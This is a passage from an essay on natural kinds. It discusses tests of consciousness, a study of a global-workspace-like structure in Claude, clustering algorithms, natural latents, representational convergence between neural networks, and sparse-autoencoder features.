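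That result is suggestive, but sedation changes much besides consciousness, so the difference may depend on alertness rather than consciousness. Shea and Bayne accept this, and want researchers to check whether each test agrees with the others across sleep, anaesthesia and different kinds of brain damage.

Researchers have come nearest to judging consciousness by mechanism with a measure called the perturbational complexity index. They stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response and calculate how far a computer can compress the recording. A simple, uniform response compresses well and gets a low score. In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index on a comparison group of 150 people who could say, at the time or after waking, whether they had experienced anything. One cut-off separated conscious from unconscious states in all of them. Some had been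 dreaming, and they scored above the cut-off although they were not responding to their surroundings.

The team then tested 43 patients in a vegetative state, and nine scored above the cutoff. A scientist who uses the method has some reason to think these nine were conscious, even if they never followed an instruction. But a complexity score is only another sign of consciousness. The fifth step remains tentative because nobody has completed the fourth.

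### One kind, several or none

Several philosophers doubt that consciousness has a single mechanism. In 2017 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues argued that the word "consciousness" conflates different things, including the availability of information throughout the brain and the brain's monitoring of its own processing. Bayne and Shea accept that scientists sometimes split a concept this way, as they did with heat and temperature, but say nobody has shown that these two replacements cover everything people meant by consciousness.

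The signs of consciousness might also have no shared underlying nature. Shea and Bayne compare this possibility with dirt, which has no hidden nature, so anything that looks dirty enough is dirty. They assume that consciousness does have a hidden nature. The method cannot prove this assumption in advance, but it could produce evidence against it if the signs turned out not to occur together.

The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that researchers already disagree about which signs of consciousness to start from, and that their choice could determine which cluster they find. Bayne and Shea reply that most researchers accept speech, deliberate action and memory as signs, and that teams with different starting points may still arrive at the same kind as they add evidence. This reply is fair for wakefulness and deep anaesthesia, but less convincing for brief perceptions that people do not report,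 because the starting points differ most there.

Henry Taylor, the critic of the category "fish", identifies the same weakness in *Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness* (2023). He argues that the method cannot tell consciousness from cognitive access, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. There may be experiences that nobody has classified as conscious. For example, people who glimpse a grid of 12 letters often say they saw them all but can name only about four. They may have experienced all 12, or only the four they could use.

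The recognised cases can't settle this, because researchers recognise an experience by someone's access to it. This is the qua problem again, since a sample of reported experiences doesn't show whether the kind they belong to is consciousness or access.

Taylor's objection seems to me the most serious of these, though it weakens negative verdicts much more than positive ones. A patient who answers questions by imagining tennis has access to information and, like other people with access, is very probably conscious. If a patient shows no sign of access, the method cannot rule out that the patient has experience without access.

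More recently, Davoody Beni (2026), in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning*, criticised the philosopher Andy Mckilliam for presenting such reasoning as neutral between theories. Davoody Beni argues that this neutrality is incompatible with choosing the best explanation of the evidence. The criticism applies less to Bayne and Shea, because they accept the label "theory-light". The method needs some assumptions about what makes an explanation good, but a researcher can use it without first choosing a complete theory of consciousness.

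### Chillies, mouse traps and octopuses

Starting with humans also risks mistaking a feature of mammalian brains for a requirement of consciousness. Researchers might find that consciousness in mammals depends on a particular loop between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. An octopus has neither structure, but that would not show whether it is conscious.

Bayne and Shea answer with an analogy to nitrogen. People ordinarily encounter nitrogen as a gas, but once chemists understood its structure, they could see that being a gas depends on temperature and pressure. Similarly, if neuroscientists learned how the mechanism produces the signs of consciousness, they might be able to tell which details are essential and which are peculiar to mammals. Bayne and Shea admit that neuroscientists might also fail, and be left with a good test for mammals but no way to judge whether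 crabs are conscious.

Mckilliam, in *Do Mechanisms Matter for Inferences About Consciousness?*, explains with an example why the mechanism matters so much. Someone who bites into a hot chilli expects the others on the bush to be hot too. The hotness of the other chillies doesn't explain anything the person has seen, but the expectation is reasonable because they all grew on one plant in the same conditions, which tends to make them alike.

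He thinks people attribute experience to others in much the same way. A scientist who had no experiences could explain human behaviour in terms of beliefs, plans and brain processes, and would have no reason to add that any of it feels like something. People add this because they know it is true of themselves and assume that others work the same way.

If a creature turned out to work in a profoundly different way from us, its behaviour would no longer be good evidence that it is conscious. Mckilliam compares this to learning that the fuel gauge in a borrowed car is stuck on empty. The gauge is then no reason to think the tank is empty, but the tank may still be empty. Similarly, the difference in mechanism doesn't show that the creature lacks experience.

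It is hard to decide what counts as profound. Mckilliam uses mouse traps as an example. A spring trap has a part that detects the mouse and a part that holds it. So does a bucket with a baited can balanced on top, because the can spins and drops the mouse into the bucket. A sheet of glue holds the mouse but has nothing that detects it. The first two traps share a mechanism that the third lacks if the mechanism is described as a detector joined to a holder, but all three are different if they are described by their materials.

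He therefore requires that the parts of a psychological model correspond, at least roughly, to parts of the animal or machine. By this standard a fish may be fairly close to a human. Fish have no neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, but some biologists think a fish's brain has counterparts to the main parts of one model of human consciousness.

Mckilliam would choose between levels by asking which one best explains why the signs of consciousness go together. If a psychological model does, the details of neurons may not matter. This is sensible, but human evidence alone may not be enough. In humans, neurons carry out whatever the psychological model describes, so the neural and psychological explanations may do equally well. Mckilliam concedes that a more detailed model may also explain more of the signs just because it is more detailed.

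Octopuses evolved large brains separately from mammals. If the same signs of consciousness came and went together in both, that would favour an explanation at a level their brains share. Researchers could look for this pattern without first deciding whether octopuses are conscious.

### Words learned from people

Unlike the woman in Owen's scanner, who said nothing but had a human brain, a chatbot can describe pain or joy at length but has no neurons.

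A language model's descriptions of feelings are weak evidence that it has any. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, which is full of accounts of feelings, so a model that did this well would describe feelings convincingly whether or not it had them. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. It is worse for machines than for animals, since an octopus that protects a wounded arm did not learn to do so from human writing. Mckilliam makes a related point about AI built specifically to show the signs of consciousness.

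Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner suggest testing a machine that has had no access to what people say about consciousness. If the machine still raised puzzles about experience, they would be harder to dismiss as imitation. The idea is good but hard to apply to language models, because removing every mention of feelings and points of view would leave little ordinary writing to train on.

Researchers can also examine a system's internal processing. Humans process some information consciously and some unconsciously. Mckilliam imagines an artificial agent that shows the same behavioural signs of consciousness as humans but processes everything in a single way. He thinks finding this would weaken the agent's behaviour as evidence of consciousness. Experiments can investigate whether a language model has a division comparable to the one between conscious and unconscious processing in humans.

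### A workspace inside Claude

Global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop, is the best-known theory of the division between conscious and unconscious processing in humans. On this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, where many of these processes can use it.

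Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, the language model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, they found a direction in its internal activity that made Claude more likely to produce that word, then or later, on average over a thousand texts. They use the name "J-space" for the part of the activity built from a few of these directions.

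The researchers then tested what the J-space does by swapping one word's direction for another's. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered "8". Its J-space contained "spider", although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

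Another experiment compared tasks that all depend on the same fact. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
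| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The swap changed the model's answers about the language but not its ability to use it. Results were similar across eight passages. Mckilliam asks about this kind of division, in which some information is available for reports and reasoning while other processing continues without it.

The J-space is also small. When the researchers split the model's internal representation of a concept into two parts, the part in the J-space accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. Yet swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the other part.

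The study's procedure matched the first steps of the natural-kind method. Gurnee and colleagues picked out the J-space by one sign, the model's readiness to put something into words, and then found that the model also used it in reasoning and that instructions about what to think of affected it. But they took their list of signs from research on human consciousness, so they were checking for a cluster they already expected.

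The swaps often failed. One test checked whether many tasks could use the same concept, for instance by replacing France with China in questions about capitals and languages. Only 76 of 192 swaps made the new answer the most likely, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. The method also finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, so the J-space at best approximates any workspace.

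Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say that the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Their involvement probably improved the work, but it is not a substitute for independent replication.

The finding makes it harder to dismiss a language model as only stringing words together, because changing an unspoken "spider" changes the number of legs in its answer. Some of the model's reports about itself also depend on its internal state. When the researchers added the direction for "lightning" while the model was processing a question about whether it had detected an implanted thought, its answer was that it had detected lightning. This is evidence that the model can report which concept is active, but not that having the concept active feels like anything.

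Gurnee and colleagues claim only to have found something like access, and take no position on experience. The blog post *J-Space* also concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Taylor's objection is stronger for language models than for humans, because researchers studying people can at least start from cases that are both accessible and conscious, while there is no undisputed case of a conscious language model.

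How closely the model resembles the brain also depends on the level of description. According to the theory, separate processes in the brain compete for the workspace, and signals travel back and forth between regions. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate input processes in the model. The sharing they observed happens in a single pass from the first layer to the last, without loops. They could not tell whether entry to the J-space involves the sudden surge of activity seen in the brain. The model does read back each word it has written before producing the next, but this channel is much narrower than the brain's loops.

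If the signs of consciousness go together in humans because information is widely available, Claude may share the relevant mechanism. If the loops are the cause, Claude probably doesn't share it. If the cause is something peculiar to living cells, then, as Bayne and Shea say, the method would leave open whether consciousness could exist in any other form. The question is which part of the human mechanism makes the signs go together, so experiments on people and animals are more likely to answer it than further experiments on Claude.

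## Categories that two different learners can share

Agreement between very different learners on a category would be good evidence that the category reflects how the world is organised. Some philosophers think computer programs that sort data can find such categories. A theorem published in 2025 gives conditions under which two learners must share such a category, and researchers have measured how much separately trained neural networks agree.

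### Clustering algorithms as finders of kinds

A clustering algorithm sorts data into groups without using examples of the right answer. In k-means, one of the most common, someone chooses the number of groups and a starting centre for each. The algorithm puts every object with its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its objects, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Suppose six animals are 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 feet long, and the two centres start at 1 and 2. At first only the shortest animal is grouped with the centre at 1, and the second centre moves to 7.6, the average of the other five. The animals of 2 and 3 feet are now nearer to the first centre, so they switch groups, and the centres settle at 2 and 11.

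David Watson, who writes on the philosophy of machine learning, claimed in 2023 that people learn to identify natural kinds "via clustering algorithms, or something very much like them". Mollema (2024), in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, explains that for Watson it makes no difference whether a brain or a computer does the clustering. Watson also thinks that several groupings of the same data can be right. An algorithm set to find two groups in a collection of photographs might separate cats from dogs, and one set to find four might separate two breeds of each.

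The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg objected that the analyst has to choose the traits and a measure of distance before the algorithm can start. In Davis's example, switching from metres to feet was enough to make the algorithm group the dolphin with the tuna instead of the cow. With well-chosen inputs the algorithm may find natural kinds, but mostly because of the analyst's choices.

Sterkenburg also cited a theorem, proved by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg in 2002, that no algorithm for grouping items by the distances between them can meet three reasonable requirements at once. First, multiplying every distance by the same number should not change the groups. Second, every possible grouping should result from some set of distances. Third, moving the members of each group closer together and the groups further apart should not change the groups. An algorithm can still meet the first and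 third requirements if someone fixes the number of groups beforehand, but that gives the analyst yet another choice to make.

Mollema reports that Watson (2023), in *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary*, answers that these choices are part of the algorithm. In restating his claim, Watson says that clustering is an essential part of any effort to identify natural kinds. He also proposes tests of success, such as whether the same groups come back when the analyst reruns the algorithm on different samples of the data.

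The problem remains even if the choices count as part of the algorithm, because two analysts who measure distance differently then have different algorithms, and Watson's claim gives no reason to trust one over the other. His test of stability helps remove accidental groups, but an algorithm that gave most weight to body shape would pass it by putting dolphins with tuna in every sample.

Mollema thinks both men go too far. Sterkenburg is too severe, because an imperfect algorithm can still help scientists approximate a kind. But the phrase "something very much like them" could cover almost anything people do when they sort things, and people did not start using the word "water" because they had clustered liquids by their H₂O content. Malt's experiments with tea and salt water are some evidence for this.

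*What are the true clusters?* (2015) sees value in one part of the idea of natural kinds, the experience that certain categories seem inescapable. But a category may seem inescapable to one person just out of habit. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, suggests a stricter standard, that natural kinds are categories that serve a wide range of other agents as well as ourselves. By this standard "mammal" does better than "whale" as American whalers used the word, since few agents other than sellers of oil would want a category of whales that left out the blue whale. The proposal still needs an account of when different agents would arrive at the same category.

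### Two learners with the same predictions

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives such an account for one kind of learner. Alice and Bob observe something that has two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each has a model in which a latent variable explains why the two parts go together. Their models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but the latent variables may be quite different.

For example, X₁ and X₂ could be two long series of tosses of the same coin. Alice's latent might be the coin's bias, its chance of landing heads. Bob could use the whole first series as his latent, which is clumsy but compatible with the same predictions. Alice wants to know when she can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he chose. Anyone who knew the value of his could then work out the value of hers.

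The answer depends on two conditions, where Λ is the latent:

```
Mediation:   P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
Redundancy:  Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)
```

Mediation means that the two parts are independent given the latent. Davis, following Wentworth, used this kind of conditional independence for dolphins. Redundancy means that someone who sees either part alone can work out the latent.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. A thermometer gives the same reading in any reasonably large region of the gas. Someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region from those in a distant region.

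The main theorem is that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines any latent that meets the redundancy condition. Suppose there are two parts, X₁ and X₂, and that Bob's latent meets the mediation condition and Alice's meets the redundancy condition. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. If Alice's latent could still be either "hot" or "cold", X₁ would sometimes indicate hot and X₂ would sometimes indicate cold, and because they are independent, both would sometimes happen at once. But redundancy requires the two parts always to agree, so Alice's latent can have only one value for each value of Bob's.

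If Alice's latent is natural, it is therefore a function of any latent Bob might use that meets the mediation condition. Only a natural latent gives her this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it, and he could likewise use X₂. Alice must therefore be able to work out her latent from either variable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Bob can always translate into Alice's terms, but she may not be able to translate into his, because his latent may contain far more detail than hers, as the full series of tosses does. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and Alice and Bob have the same category under different names.

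### When the conditions hold only roughly

Few real quantities meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing only one part. The mediation error measures how far the parts are from being independent given the latent. If one latent has a mediation error of ε₁ and another has a redundancy error of ε₂, someone who knows the first has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty left about the second.

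In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. Given the bias, the two batches are exactly independent, so the mediation error is zero. The winning side is nearly always the same in both batches, and seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winning side in the other. A figure this small is expected, because the winning side is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6 per cent. According to the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winning side.

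With more than two parts, the redundancy condition is very demanding, since each part alone must determine the latent. One example in *Natural Latents* doesn't really fit this definition. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as roughly natural over 1,000 rolls, because any 999 give about the same estimate. But their definition requires each single roll to reveal the bias, which one roll can't do. They recommend dividing the rolls into two batches of 500, each enough for a good estimate. The bias then roughly meets the condition, although only the division of the rolls has changed.

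### Lineage and habitat as latents

How someone divides the observations matters just as much with whales. Suppose a learner is equally likely to meet a tuna, a dolphin, a cow or a lizard, the four animals used earlier to compare ancestry and habitat. The learner records whether the animal gives milk, has three bones in the middle ear, is streamlined, and has fins or flippers. Two latents, lineage (mammal or not) and habitat (water or land), together account for all four traits.

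If one part instead holds the two anatomical traits and the other holds the two traits of body shape, the pair of latents meets the mediation condition, because a learner who knows both latents has nothing left to find out. But the pair fails the redundancy condition. Milk and ear bones show that the animal is a mammal, but not whether it is a dolphin or a cow, so a full bit of uncertainty about habitat remains. Body shape likewise leaves a full bit of uncertainty about lineage.

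Other ways of dividing the same traits give different results.

| First part | Second part | Lineage alone | Habitat alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | Ear bones | Natural | Not natural | Not natural |
| Streamlining | Fins or flippers | Not natural | Natural | Not natural |
| Milk, ear bones | Streamlining, fins or flippers | Not natural | Not natural | Not natural |
| Milk, streamlining | Ear bones, fins or flippers | Not natural | Not natural | Natural |

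When both parts are anatomical traits, either one reveals the lineage, and once the lineage is known, neither trait gives any more information about the other. Habitat meets the same conditions when both parts are body-shape traits. In the last row, each part combines an anatomical trait with a body-shape trait, so either part reveals both lineage and habitat. Lineage alone is not enough in that row because, among mammals, a streamlined body is still evidence of flippers.

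The theorem therefore gives no reason to group dolphins with cows rather than with tuna. Alice and Bob will share the category "mammal" if they compare anatomical traits, and "swimmer" if they compare traits of body shape. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the learners can agree on a way to divide what they observe. The theorem improves on clustering because nobody has to choose a measure of distance, but somebody still has to choose the traits and the division. A model such as CrossCat could produce a candidate division, but only of traits that someone has listed.

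The result also depends on how common whales are. Suppose the learner meets 45 cows, 45 tuna, 5 dolphins and 5 lizards. Body shape is then good evidence of lineage, because 45 of the 50 land animals are mammals, and seeing only the shape reduces the uncertainty about lineage from 1 bit to 0.47. Without the dolphins and lizards, the uncertainty would fall to zero. "Mammal" and "land animal" would then pick out the same animals, and the learner would need only one natural latent instead of two.

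Recording more traits of each animal would change the result again. A dolphin's tail lies flat while a tuna's stands upright, and a cow's legs are under its body while a lizard's stick out sideways, so a more detailed record of body shape could show lineage. A dolphin's muscles are also unusually rich in a protein that stores oxygen for long dives, so its internal anatomy gives a sign of its habitat. With enough such traits, either part would show both lineage and habitat, and the pair would come close to being natural across anatomy and shape. The pair fails in the table partly because the list of traits is short.

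For a single species such as the bottlenose dolphin, the two parts have to be two animals. A few cells from either the head or the tail of one dolphin contain its whole genome, so those two parts would share everything peculiar to that individual. If the parts are two unrelated bottlenose dolphins, cells from either reveal the species, and someone who already knows the species can learn little more about one dolphin from the other.

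The guarantee covers only observations that both learners can predict. A whaler who had never seen the inside of a whale had no predictions about its heart, so the theorem does not guarantee that he shared a category that Mitchill based on hearts.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell think that, in practice, different learners mostly converge on the same categories, and their evidence includes work on neural networks. A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers called the input's representation. The numbers don't mean the same thing in different networks, but researchers can compare which inputs each network gives similar representations.

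Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They named the idea after Plato's image of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this comparison, pictures and text would be two sets of shadows, and networks would recover the same world from either set.

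"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested whether vision networks and language models group things alike, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, the researchers listed the ten other pictures that a vision network placed nearest to it, and the ten other captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. The score was the average share of items that the two lists had in common. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance, and identical ones would score 1.

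Language models that were better at predicting text tended to agree more with the vision networks, but the highest agreement score was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether that score reflects strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with most of the structure unexplained. They also compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another.

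Their explanation is that few representations are good for many tasks at once, that larger networks are more likely to find them, and that networks tend towards simple solutions. They also give a proof for an idealised world made of separate events. Certain networks learn by distinguishing things that occur near each other from things paired at random. With enough data, the similarity such a network gives to two things, a and b, will equal, apart from a constant, the logarithm of

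```
P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))
```

This ratio shows how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. If dogs and leads each appear in one scene in 100, they would appear together by chance in one scene in 10,000. If they actually appear together in one scene in 200, the ratio is 50. As long as every event has exactly one picture and one description, the ratio is also 50 in the text, and both networks end up with the same similarities.

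Real pictures and descriptions do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can fully convey a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The proof shows how two networks could converge, but experiments are needed to measure how far they do.

### Shuffled captions and 15 million pictures

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways large networks can appear to agree by chance. Some measures compare the similarities between all the inputs at once, and these give higher scores to networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, so networks with more layers are more likely to match by chance.

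To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only agreement above what shuffled captions usually produce. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. When they measured overall similarity with a standard method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correction reduced the correlation between agreement and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are near one another but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

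The correction may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that it can cancel a trend when applied to the best match over all layers. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and agreement from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict the drop from each network's own properties, without comparing the networks to each other. When they used the middle or last layer instead of the best match, the corrected trend did not reverse. So the shuffling test supports agreement about neighbours but doesn't rule out wider agreement.

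*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offers further evidence for wider agreement by comparing the shortest network of links that joins all the inputs in each representation. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language networks share connect an input to its nearest neighbour, so most of this evidence repeats the neighbour test.

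The neighbour test has its own weakness, because 1,024 pictures are very few. If the collection has only one other car, both networks may pick it as the nearest match to a car because nothing else is closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more pictures to choose from, the vision network could find a car in the same pose, while the language model could find a caption about the same model of car.

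Shi and colleagues reply that this fall is at least partly due to scale. Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of 1,024 pictures but less than a millionth of 15 million, so the larger test requires agreement about much finer differences. Koepke and colleagues accept this, and report that agreement held steady when they always used the nearest 1 per cent. But pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Networks of the same type can therefore agree on the finer differences, and the agreement breaks down between pictures and text.

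The trend with ability may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the stronger recent models agreed with the vision networks less than the 2024 trend predicted. When they used tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. They kept the vision networks fixed, so better ones might raise agreement again.

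### Agreement about the world or about the data

Networks can agree for reasons that have little to do with how the world is organised. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more alike before training (a CKA score of 0.864) than after it (0.612), so some of their similarity must come from their shared design. Shared design is a much weaker explanation for agreement between pictures and captions. A photograph of a dolphin and the word "dolphin" have nothing in common as inputs, so we wouldn't expect two untrained networks to give them the same neighbours.

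Networks' representations may also align because their data have the same biases. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the reported alignment reflects accidental correlations. Shuffling the captions controls for chance, but not for a bias that pictures and text share. If people mostly photograph cows in fields and mostly write about cows in fields, both networks will place cows near grass, and both will handle a cow on a beach poorly. Similarly, according to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), representations do align, but there is no good reason to add that they are approaching a deeper reality behind the data.

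*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the Platonic hypothesis without specifying what to compare and what counts as the same. The tests support this, because their results change with the number of neighbours, the layer and the collection of pictures, much as the natural latent for the dolphin depends on how its traits are divided.

Natural latents suggest one reason why agreement between pictures and text should be coarse. If a picture is one part and its caption the other, only information that someone could work out from either alone meets the redundancy condition. That would include the presence of a car, but not its pose if the caption leaves this out. The theorem does not strictly apply, because a network trained only on pictures makes no predictions about captions, but the coarse agreement is consistent with it.

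Longer captions narrow the gap but don't close it, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words and found that the improvement stalled at between 100 and 250 words. By then, language and vision networks agreed on which pictures were most alike only 51 to 58 per cent as well as two vision networks did. The remaining difference seems to come from how much weight each network gives to the details. A vision network may group two cars because they face the same way, while a language network may give the pose little weight even when the captions mention it, just as an engineer who knows that dolphins give milk may still group them with tuna.

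## Concepts found inside neural networks

Two networks can classify the same pictures as similar without anyone knowing what concepts either network uses. To identify those concepts, researchers look for features, which are directions or units in a network's internal activity that they take to stand for concepts. They can identify a feature by the inputs that activate it, by its effect on the network's output, or by both. The two descriptions often conflict, and then it is unclear which concept, if any, the researchers have found.

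### Reading a concept with a probe

A probe is a second, usually much simpler model that receives only the numbers that represent a word inside a language model. To test for the concept "plural", a researcher collects words labelled singular or plural, records the language model's numbers for each, and trains the probe to predict the label. If the probe also does well on new words, the numbers contain information about whether a word is plural.

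Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare looking for concepts inside a neural network to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. Researchers have looked inside a network trained only to predict the next move in the game Othello and recovered the state of the board.

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output.

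Researchers can check whether a model uses a feature by changing it. After the word "People", a language model will give "are" a higher probability than "is". If a researcher changes the feature for grammatical number from plural to singular and "is" becomes more probable, the model was using that feature. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside Claude was the same kind of test.

### Splitting activity into features

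A probe finds only concepts that someone has thought to label. Looking at single neurons doesn't help much, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long list, or dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the quantity that training makes as small as possible (some versions add a third term, for instance to bring unused features back into use):

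```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f)
```

Here x is the larger network's activity and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, so the first term is small when the reconstruction is accurate. The list f records how strongly each feature is active. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ is the penalty's weight.

Leask and colleagues illustrate a side effect of the penalty with coloured shapes. In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions, all at right angles to one another, and a blue square produces activity of 1 along "blue" and 1 along "square". An autoencoder with six features can learn one for each colour and one for each shape, and then represents the blue square with two features, each at a strength of 1. An autoencoder with nine features can instead learn one for each combination, and then represents the blue square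 with a single feature at a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

Both autoencoders reconstruct the blue square perfectly, so the first term of the loss is zero. A common form of the penalty adds up the strengths, which gives a loss of 2λ for the small autoencoder and 1.41λ for the large one. The large one does better, although it no longer has a feature for "blue" or for "square".

The sparsity penalty used to train a sparse autoencoder depends only on the features that are active at the same time, not on the total number in its dictionary. With enough features, the autoencoder could learn one for swimming mammals without learning one for swimmers or for mammals. CrossCat, the statistical model of how people sort animals, had the opposite tendency because it was biased towards having few categories.

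### Dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the units a network actually uses. Leask and colleagues call such units canonical if they are unique, complete and impossible to divide further. To look for canonical units, they trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They also studied two autoencoders for Google's newer Gemma 2 model.

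The small autoencoders' dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, reconstruction error was 0.29 higher than usual in the second-smallest autoencoder and 0.59 higher in the smallest. The smallest autoencoder had therefore missed some information, and had not just divided it up differently.

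The features of large dictionaries also seemed divisible. Leask and colleagues trained a further autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features, to see whether it could build them from a dictionary of only 2,304 directions. The autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. To check these parts, they gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they came from. The model chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 features, against 20 per cent expected from guessing.

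This is good evidence that no single dictionary size is right, but weaker evidence about what the features are made of. On average, the parts explained only about 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. The parts listed for Einstein would also fit Emil Fischer, a German chemist who won a Nobel Prize, so whatever makes the feature specific to Einstein may be in the variation they leave unexplained. The additional autoencoder also has its own penalty and chosen size, and a different size might have given different parts.

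Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. This resembles Watson's view that a clustering algorithm can correctly find either cats and dogs or their breeds. However, the choice of size doesn't determine every feature, since the other 879 features in the second-smallest dictionary had close matches in the smallest, some of them almost identical. Features that recur across sizes are better candidates for natural kinds than those that appear at only one, for much the same reason that a natural latent is a better candidate than a summary only one learner uses.

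### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

The directions, or features, that a sparse autoencoder finds come without labels. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what the texts have in common. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that this leaves out the feature's effect on the model's output. One of their examples activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes words about war more likely. Together, these two descriptions suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

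They compared descriptions based on inputs with descriptions based on outputs for 12,160 features and neurons in four language models. To make the second kind, they listed the words that a feature's direction most favours, or amplified the feature and recorded which words became more likely. Each description then had to pass two tests:

1. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average.
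2. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote, and did the same with two features chosen at random. The description passed if another language model could match it to the right set of texts, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

Descriptions based on inputs did better on the first test and descriptions based on outputs did better on the second, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two generally gave the best results on both tests.

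The researchers also read the input and output descriptions of 100 features in Gemma 2, using only descriptions that had passed the tests. In 41 per cent of pairs, the two descriptions were much the same. In 23 per cent, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and in another 23 per cent the two covered different but complementary aspects. One such feature responded to political events and milestones, and made words for days, weeks and months more likely. The remaining 13 per cent had no clear relation.

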